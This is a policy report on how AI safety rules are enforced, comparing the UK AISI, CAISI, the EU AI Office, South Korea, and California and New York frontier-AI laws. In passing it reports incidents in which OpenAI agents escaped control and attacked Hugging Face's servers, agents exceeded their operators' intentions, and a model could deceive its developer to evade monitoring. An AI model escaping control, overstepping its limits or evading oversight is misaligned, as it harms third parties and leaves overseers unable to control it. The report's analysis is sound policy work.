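Enforcing a safety rule takes five steps. A law or contract has to create a clear duty, for example to test a model for help with biological weapons before release. Somebody then needs access to evidence, such as internal documents or the model itself, and must judge whether the company has done its duty. If it hasn't, an authority orders it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and a penalty gives the company a reason to obey.

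Strength in one step can't easily make up for weakness in another. Suppose the duty is clear and each of the other four steps succeeds 80% of the time. A violator then pays the penalty in about 41% of cases. In the game-theoretic example with a penalty of 5 and a compliance cost of 2, a developer complies only if the chance of punishment exceeds 40%, so 41% is barely enough. If the authority gets access only half the time, the chance of punishment falls to 26% and breaking the rule is profitable.

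The table compares three bodies with South Korea, which divides the work between an institute and a ministry.

| Step | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on frontier developers | No specific law | No federal law | AI Act | AI Basic Act |
| Access to evidence | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand documents and access to models | Ministry can demand documents and investigate |
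| Judgement | Reports findings, with no pass mark | Reports findings, with no pass mark | Can find that a company has broken the Act | Ministry decides; institute supplies expertise |
| Order | None | None | Can require fixes or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

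UK AISI and CAISI can evaluate a model only if the company gives them access. Other parts of government sometimes use powers the institutes lack, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. California and New York also have laws that impose duties on large developers, but CAISI doesn't enforce them.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a government research centre for electronics and telecommunications. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce the risks and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law therefore provides for all five steps, but the last one, the fine, is very small. The maximum is about $20,000, which is negligible for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, and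 the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. To enforce an order, the ministry would have to rely mostly on a company's wish to avoid embarrassment or to stay on good terms with it.

### How the EU AI Office's powers work

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document how they built and tested their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, the company must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

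These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the new powers come from four articles of the Act, which correspond closely to the last four steps of enforcement.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these don't settle whether the provider complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluations can take place before release, although the Act doesn't make companies wait for approval.

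Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such mechanism. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying duties.

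By December 2026, the Office had used the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

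No compulsory evaluation, order or fine appears to have become public by early December. On 2 December, Mätzler was still treating the August requests as the sign of active enforcement, which suggests that the Office had not yet fined anyone. Four months is too short to judge the Office's powers, since EU competition cases often take years. But there is not yet any public evidence that the powers have made a frontier model safer.

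The threat of having to withdraw a model probably matters more to a large developer than the threat of a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 3% of sales. In the game-theoretic example, where full sales are worth 10 and compliance costs 2, that fine is 0.3, while an order to withdraw the model costs 2.5 if Europe accounts for a quarter of sales. Real compliance is unlikely to cost a fifth of sales, so a fine may be a stronger deterrent than the example suggests, but a company in a close race might still rather pay a fine than delay a model.

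A developer can also avoid the Office by not selling in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles both text and images, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that developers will also withhold models from Britain, whose smaller market gives them less reason to accept its rules.

The Office may also be understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI has nearly three times as many technical staff, even though it can only ask for access. The Office can supplement its staff with outside experts and tips. It has opened a complaints tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and one for firms that build products on general-purpose models and suspect that a provider is breaking the rules.

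The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows why the EU needs such sources. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Act's duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but its definition of these incidents centres on deaths, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. OpenAI may therefore have had no obligation to report an attack on another company's servers. If so, the duty was too narrow, and stronger penalties would not have helped.

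### The House of Commons report

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gave strong support to the case for similar powers in Britain. The committee's 11 MPs come from three parties, and most belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It warns that a company that cooperates by choice can still withhold a new model until after release, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when the government disagrees with it about safety.

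Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without British testing had already shown that institutes can fail to get access to models. Disclosure of incidents has worked better so far. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several cases over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had each reported incidents themselves. But nobody can count the incidents that companies did not disclose. Disagreements about safety are just as hard to count because companies and institutes don't usually publish them.

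The committee lists ten gaps in British law and policy. They affect every step of enforcement:

| Step | Gaps that the committee found |
|---|---|
| Duty | No definitions of acceptable harm and risk; too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company; no safety evidence before release |
| Access to evidence | No legal power to access models; no mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
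| Judgement | No independent verification of companies' safety claims |
| Order | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Penalty | Inadequate liability for harm and redress for victims |

The lack of definitions may be the most awkward gap to fill. UK AISI can report that a model helps novices with a dangerous task twice as often as the previous model did, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much. The committee thinks ministers who answer to Parliament should make this decision. Without a threshold, officials with the power to stop a release would have to improvise, much as the US government did with Fable 5.

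Timing matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A power to stop such a release is therefore useful only if the authority sees the model beforehand. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose models are increasingly open-weight, cheap and easy to adopt. It also acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British order could restrict the sale or use of their models in Britain but not stop them from publishing weights elsewhere.

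The committee makes recommendations on each gap and asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws will fit together. It considers five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. A general duty to prevent harm would resemble British workplace safety law, which requires employers to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Legislators would not have to foresee every danger, but companies and courts would have to work out what is reasonable, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to test a model.

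In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by reports that the UK AISI could not access some developers' models, and its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked powers (Computer Weekly). After the Hugging Face attack, his successor, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules applied to reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

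### The government's response

Ministers normally have two months to reply to a committee's report, but they do not appear to have formally replied to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. Their position has shifted, but not towards giving UK AISI powers. In September 2025, the government believed that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.

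Under regulation at the point of use, a medical regulator, for example, checks an AI product for hospitals, but nobody is made responsible for the general-purpose model underneath. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems. This resembles the situation modelled by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak standard that applies only to firms adapting a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe.

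On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed four international principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange in which he explained them to MPs. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, and Byrne replied that the principles echoed many in his committee's report.

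However, agreement on principles has not produced a legal duty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered UK AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. It also mentions another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber-defences and the protection of public services. It promises a cyber-security law under which essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. A hospital would therefore have to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but developing the agent would not create an equivalent duty. Reynolds then rejected compulsory testing in December.

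UK AISI's advice did have an effect in this case. In a letter that Burnham published the same day, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham attributed his decision to speak out to the institute, the AI companies and other leaders. A body without legal powers can evidently help change a prime minister's mind, but it is not yet clear whether this will lead to binding obligations for companies.

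### Whether powers would improve testing

A legal right of access would stop careless companies from refusing tests. It would also give an institute less reason to keep quiet about bad results, because the institute could not lose its access by reporting them. When testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, the company currently decides. An institute with the power to issue orders could overrule it.

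British legal powers might not have prevented the dispute of September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British law that conflicted with a request from the White House. They could have satisfied both governments by keeping the new models from British customers until American officials had finished, which would have left UK AISI without early access and British businesses without the models.

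Companies might also tell a regulator less than they tell an institute. Anthropic gave government testers internal documents that included known weaknesses, and it would probably have had lawyers review them first if the testers could have fined it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar difficulty in 1975, when it set up a programme for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots might hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

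This precedent favours separate bodies for testing and policing, but AI has too few developers for anonymous reporting to work well. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because there are many thousands of others. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator that read an anonymous account of a flaw in one could probably guess which company had built it.

Separation also requires a rule about which findings the institute passes to the regulator. If UK AISI had to pass on everything, companies would treat it as part of the regulator, but if it could pass on nothing, its findings would have no more legal effect than they do now. One compromise would be to report only serious flaws that a company has failed to fix by an agreed date. Companies would then have a reason to be open about flaws early, because UK AISI would not report the ones they fixed on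 time.

Speed is a weaker objection to legal powers, because a company that wants to fix a flaw can do so just as quickly under a regulator. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, faster than any formal procedure could have managed, but powers matter when a company doesn't want to fix a flaw. A government witness raised a better objection in evidence published by UK Parliament, saying that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes this fast. A law that named particular tests could be out of date within months. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the duty in the law and leaving the methods to guidance. The business committee also wants more flexible regulation.

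There is little evidence on how legal powers affect recruitment. Araujo and colleagues thought that the early institutes avoided much bureaucracy because they regulated nobody. The difference in size between UK AISI and the EU's evaluation unit fits this idea, but the two bodies' budgets or the EU's hiring rules could equally explain it. In 2024, UK AISI described a statutory footing as a critical step, so its leaders evidently didn't expect a legal mandate to drive away their staff. The business committee, however, insists that any reform protect both voluntary cooperation and access to talent.

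A narrow set of powers would meet many of these objections. Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models before release, require developers to report serious incidents, and penalise companies for refusing to comply or lying, but not for flaws in their models. Companies would then lose little by being candid. The EU's rules already include fines for withholding information, so if companies that deal with both bodies share as much with the AI Office as with UK AISI, the argument about candour will look much weaker. Companies would still decide whether to release a model unless ministers also took a power to block its release.

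The effect of legal powers on public trust is even less clear. The business committee believes that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust, but it does not measure how much trust legal powers would restore. The same government witness listed public-sector expertise, "not least through the AI Security Institute", as the first building block of trust. Most Americans in the Verasight poll wanted the government to be able to block risky systems, but most in the Pew survey doubted that it could regulate AI well. Giving a regulator legal powers would meet the public's demand, but people might trust it only after seeing it use those powers sensibly.

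### When public bodies should do the testing

A government could also leave much of the testing to private auditors and supervise them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing audit regimes to work out when this makes sense. Eight were American and covered aircraft safety, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, medical software, and cyber-security at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

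For each regime, Stein and colleagues estimated how "critical" the audits were. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, failures could hurt third parties, checking is expensive, and the auditor sees sensitive information. They used rough indicators, such as government secrecy classifications for sensitivity and the share of technical standards still in development for uncertainty. They then looked at who designed the audits, who collected the evidence, who judged it and who checked the auditors.

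Public bodies were more involved in the more critical regimes. In aviation and nuclear cyber-security, they played a large part in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors did both and the government supervised them. A faulty radio device does relatively little harm, and there are far too many devices for officials to test each one. Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the industry, which keeps the number of audits manageable.

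Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is, and then who has the staff, expertise and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. Finally, it picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit, which can be a public body, an auditor the government appoints, one the company chooses, or the company's own staff. An auditor the company chooses has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again.

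When the method is applied to AI, the result depends on the type of test. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. Many are cheap and standardised, so private auditors can often run them, as Scale AI did with DualChem. White-box tests examine the model's inner workings, and gray-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in white-box and gray-box tests for critical risks, such as biological weapons. UK AISI already roughly follows this recommendation by attacking models with their safeguards removed.

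Stein and colleagues would leave audits of companies' management and security mostly to private firms under public oversight, because auditors in other industries already do similar work. This argument is less convincing for security audits, because they acknowledge that these involve sensitive information, which is one of their own reasons for involving the government. An auditor could learn how a company protects its model weights, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know.

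The comparison also casts doubt on the outside auditors that six companies promised to hire by the end of 2026. By Stein and colleagues' reasoning, company-selected auditors are suitable only when the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard. Frontier models meet neither condition. Government-appointed auditors would be a better fit, and the Gujarat trial gives some experimental support for this, since a package of reforms that included randomly assigning auditors greatly reduced false reports.

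An auditor's dependence on the company can affect both what the auditor finds and what the public learns. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may have been justified on security grounds, but outsiders can't tell which, and an evaluator that works by agreement with the company has little power to insist on disclosure.

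Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked. The cases show what governments do, which may reflect political history as much as good design. A public body with the final say can also depend on the company it regulates for most of its information. Aviation has one of the most heavily public regimes in the comparison, yet Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

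Staff numbers are as important as legal authority. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, and suggest paying for them partly with industry fees. The EU's evaluation unit has far fewer. UK AISI is closer to that number and examines roughly 15 models a year, which plausibly covers most of the important ones. If the number of frontier developers grows, private auditors will have to do more of the routine tests so that public testers can concentrate on the dangerous ones.

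Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis, so their comparison can't settle whether a public body that tests AI should also penalise companies. In other industries, the FAA and the American nuclear regulator both inspect companies and penalise them, which suggests that one body can do both jobs. But the FAA still needed NASA to collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes.

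## State AI laws in the United States as substitute or complement

No federal law in the United States requires frontier developers to test their models or follow a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which carry penalties that CAISI cannot impose. But no state appears to have a testing team like CAISI's, or its access to unreleased models. The states and CAISI could therefore complement each other, but the federal government has spent the past year trying to displace the state laws.

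### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo yearly outside audits. After the veto, a group of experts proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 follows it. Companies decide how to manage the risks and disclose what they do, and the state is supposed to check.

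SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A threshold like this will miss capable models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only some kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyber-attack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

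When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These confidential summaries and the reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. The public can therefore read a company's promises but can see little of the evidence on whether it keeps them. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents.

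New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York replaced much of the act's text with that of California's SB 53 but kept several New York provisions.

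| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations in training | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
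| Who can write detailed rules | The legislature, which gets yearly advice from a state department | The new office |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

The New York penalty figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When Hochul signed the original bill, she announced a higher cap of $3 million for repeat violations.

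New York's power to write detailed rules is probably the most important difference. If a framework is too vague to enforce, the New York office may be able to demand more detail. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version replaced it with recommendations to the legislature.

### From a broken promise to a penalty

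In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by departing from its own safety framework. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman called the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cyber-security. The group argued that a model in this category needed safeguards to stop it acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". The state does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

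If the state pursued such a case, it would not need to show that anyone was harmed. An analysis by the California Legislature explains that a large developer is liable for failing to follow its own framework, and that the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Some breaches would be easy to prove. If a framework promises an outside test before every release and the company skips one, the attorney general would need only the company's records.

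The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be much harder, because somebody would have to measure how long the model could work unaided, and OpenAI could call its own experts to report a different result. To support a claim that a safeguard was weaker than the framework promised, testers would have to attack the safeguard, preferably in the version that customers were using at the time. SB 53 also excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, so the state might have to show what a competent developer would have known.

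CAISI does this kind of testing. If it had examined the model before release, its results would be excellent evidence, because they would come from outside the company and predate the dispute. But SB 53 cannot make a federal body hand over its findings. Companies might also become more guarded with CAISI if they expected its reports to reach a state prosecutor, a problem that a British institute with powers to punish could also face. The Californian attorney general, Rob Bonta, has planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain. These staff should help the state understand a company's documents, but they would not replace months of access to a model.

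Even a successful case might not deter a large developer. Suppose that finishing a safeguard would delay a release and cost the company $50 million in lost sales. A fine of $1 million would not change its decision, even if it were certain. The state would have to prove at least 50 such violations for the fines to match the lost sales, so deterrence depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A public ruling that the company had broken its own safety promise could well cost it more than the fine, especially if business customers took the ruling seriously.

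SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise framework with demanding thresholds is easier to breach than a vague one. The law limits this incentive a little by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

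### The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuit against OpenAI

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The attack nonetheless looked like the kind of event the law was written for. A loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

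This gap is much like the one in the EU's rules on incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the stronger one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but in August it asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards". That makes it harder to argue that only people outside the industry think the law is too weak, although a company under investigation also has reasons to appear cooperative.

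Bonta announced an investigation in September. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served OpenAI with a subpoena and was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. These allegations sound much like a breach of SB 53.

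However, the legal claims rest on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. The internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored may not have been part of its published framework. The older laws also let the state ask for more than a fine, and Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

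The fines could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the maximum as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But Californian courts can count every misleading message to the public as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted each of the company's misleading communications.

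OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but the larger number matters whoever wins the case, because the public had not learned it through SB 53's reporting duty or the company's voluntary disclosures. It emerged because an official could demand an answer. According to the complaint, OpenAI still refused to describe all the incidents in detail, and its replies consisted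 largely of public material and redacted messages.

Other states are also interested. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of 15 states asked the company to account for the attack. Pennsylvania's attorney general is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so officials from both parties share the concern.

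### The first year of SB 53

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California should implement SB 53, that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. Governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The study therefore argues for trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, as long as public bodies verify what the companies say.

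The study's recommendations suggest that verification is the weaker half of this arrangement. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that can test companies' claims. They also want the government to get enough information about serious incidents, and the state to prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to review first.

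The incidents at OpenAI show why that last choice is difficult. If companies had to report every loss of control, a small office might receive hundreds of reports about minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file, but if they had to report only deaths and injuries, the office would not learn about an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A competent technical body could help by defining levels of severity, as Anthropic and other companies have begun to do for jailbreaks.

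Qualified people are scarce, and the study's own contributors have been in demand. Since working on it, one of the writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state has to compete for specialists with the companies it oversees.

California has also started to set up outside checks on AI. According to Moses, one law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors, with the criteria due by May 2027. An audit will be relevant if someone later sues the developer, but it won't decide the case. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September, Newsom asked officials for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and broader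 incident reporting. Any new statute would normally take effect the following January at the earliest, which is slow for the industry.

### Whether states can replace a national institute

The first argument that states can do an institute's job is that their laws carry penalties. A state attorney general can demand documents, sue, and ask a judge to order changes. States can also act when Congress doesn't. California went from a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit in about two months, while Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December.

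This is a good argument for state laws, but it does not make an institute redundant. Of the five steps of enforcement, the states are strongest on the duty, the order and the penalty. They can also obtain documents, though the OpenAI case shows how hard a company can resist. They are weakest on technical judgement. SB 53 gives officials no right to examine a model before release, and a court order to use "adequate" containment does little good if nobody on the state's side can say what would be adequate.

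A state can get some of this expertise by paying an independent evaluator or using UK AISI's published tests. But classified tests, early access to models and access to versions without safeguards currently depend on agreements with national governments. The fifty states could hardly each negotiate such agreements, and developers would be right to worry about the security of their models if they did.

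### How state law can give force to national standards

State law and a national body look more useful together. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and the company must then follow any standard it has written into the framework. For example, NIST might finish its draft guidance on measuring uplift, and a developer might promise to use it when testing for help with biological weapons. If the developer then ran a much smaller test than the guidance recommends, the attorney general could compare the test with the guidance to show that the developer had broken its promise. CAISI would have changed the company's legal position without gaining any powers.

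The requirement to disclose outside evaluations could give companies a slightly stronger reason to let a government institute test their models. A company that agrees can say so in its release report, while one that refuses all outside evaluators has to disclose that none was involved. This incentive works only if customers or investors read the reports, and the law does not require a company to publish everything the institute found.

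Both states also let a federal standard replace part of their own law. California's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting incidents if it is at least roughly as strict as SB 53. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates SB 53 and California can penalise it. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company could therefore send one report to the federal government instead of one to each state, but it would still face state penalties for not sending it.

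This arrangement is about as close as American law comes to treating states and a national body as complements, but so far it has little to apply to. It covers only incident reports, so it wouldn't let a federal test replace a state requirement for a safety framework. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the federal testing framework is unpublished, so states can't judge whether it is as strict as their own rules. The security incident reporting that Trump's AI task force called for in October could become the first suitable standard if the government sets it out in a public document.

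### Objections to state rules

Critics of state rules worry that companies will face conflicting duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 contrasted a single national standard with "50 discordant State ones". So far, however, the state laws on frontier models have become more alike. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The laws would truly conflict if one state required something that the other prohibited, and they contain no obvious example of this.

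Companies will still have some extra costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes parts of the New York law as a "marked departure" from California's, and the new office could widen the gap through its rules. These costs should be manageable for companies with revenue above $500 million. The objection is much stronger for AI laws that apply to small firms or to everyday uses such as hiring, where dozens of states may regulate the same product differently.

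The objection that state offices have too little technical expertise is harder to dismiss. An office without technical staff could waste companies' time with poor questions or, more likely, accept poor answers. A national institute could provide the expertise while the states impose the penalties, but only if the federal government wanted state enforcement to succeed, and the current one does not. In the meantime, the states could share a technical team or adopt each other's assessments, which would cost far less than building several teams.

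Critics also object that state rules have effects beyond the state's borders. A developer trains one model for the whole country and is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for California, so California's legislators can influence what people in Texas use, even though Texans did not elect them. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this objection in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs must be housed if their meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. The harms also cross borders, since an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack a server anywhere, but that is a reason for national rules, not for preferring California's. A requirement to publish a framework is easier to defend than a state order blocking a model nationwide.

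### Preemption in December 2026

The federal government has tried to preempt the state laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. Trump's December 2025 executive order told agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't displace state laws by itself, because executive orders direct federal agencies and do not bind the states. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and Moses lists California's laws among its targets. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and no court appears to have blocked it.

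Companies can also challenge state AI laws themselves. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's argument that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but each redaction makes a framework harder for outsiders to check.

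Congress has the clearest power to preempt state laws but has struggled to agree on how to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal duties. More recent proposals offer something in exchange for preemption.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind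 would undergo audits twice a year, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

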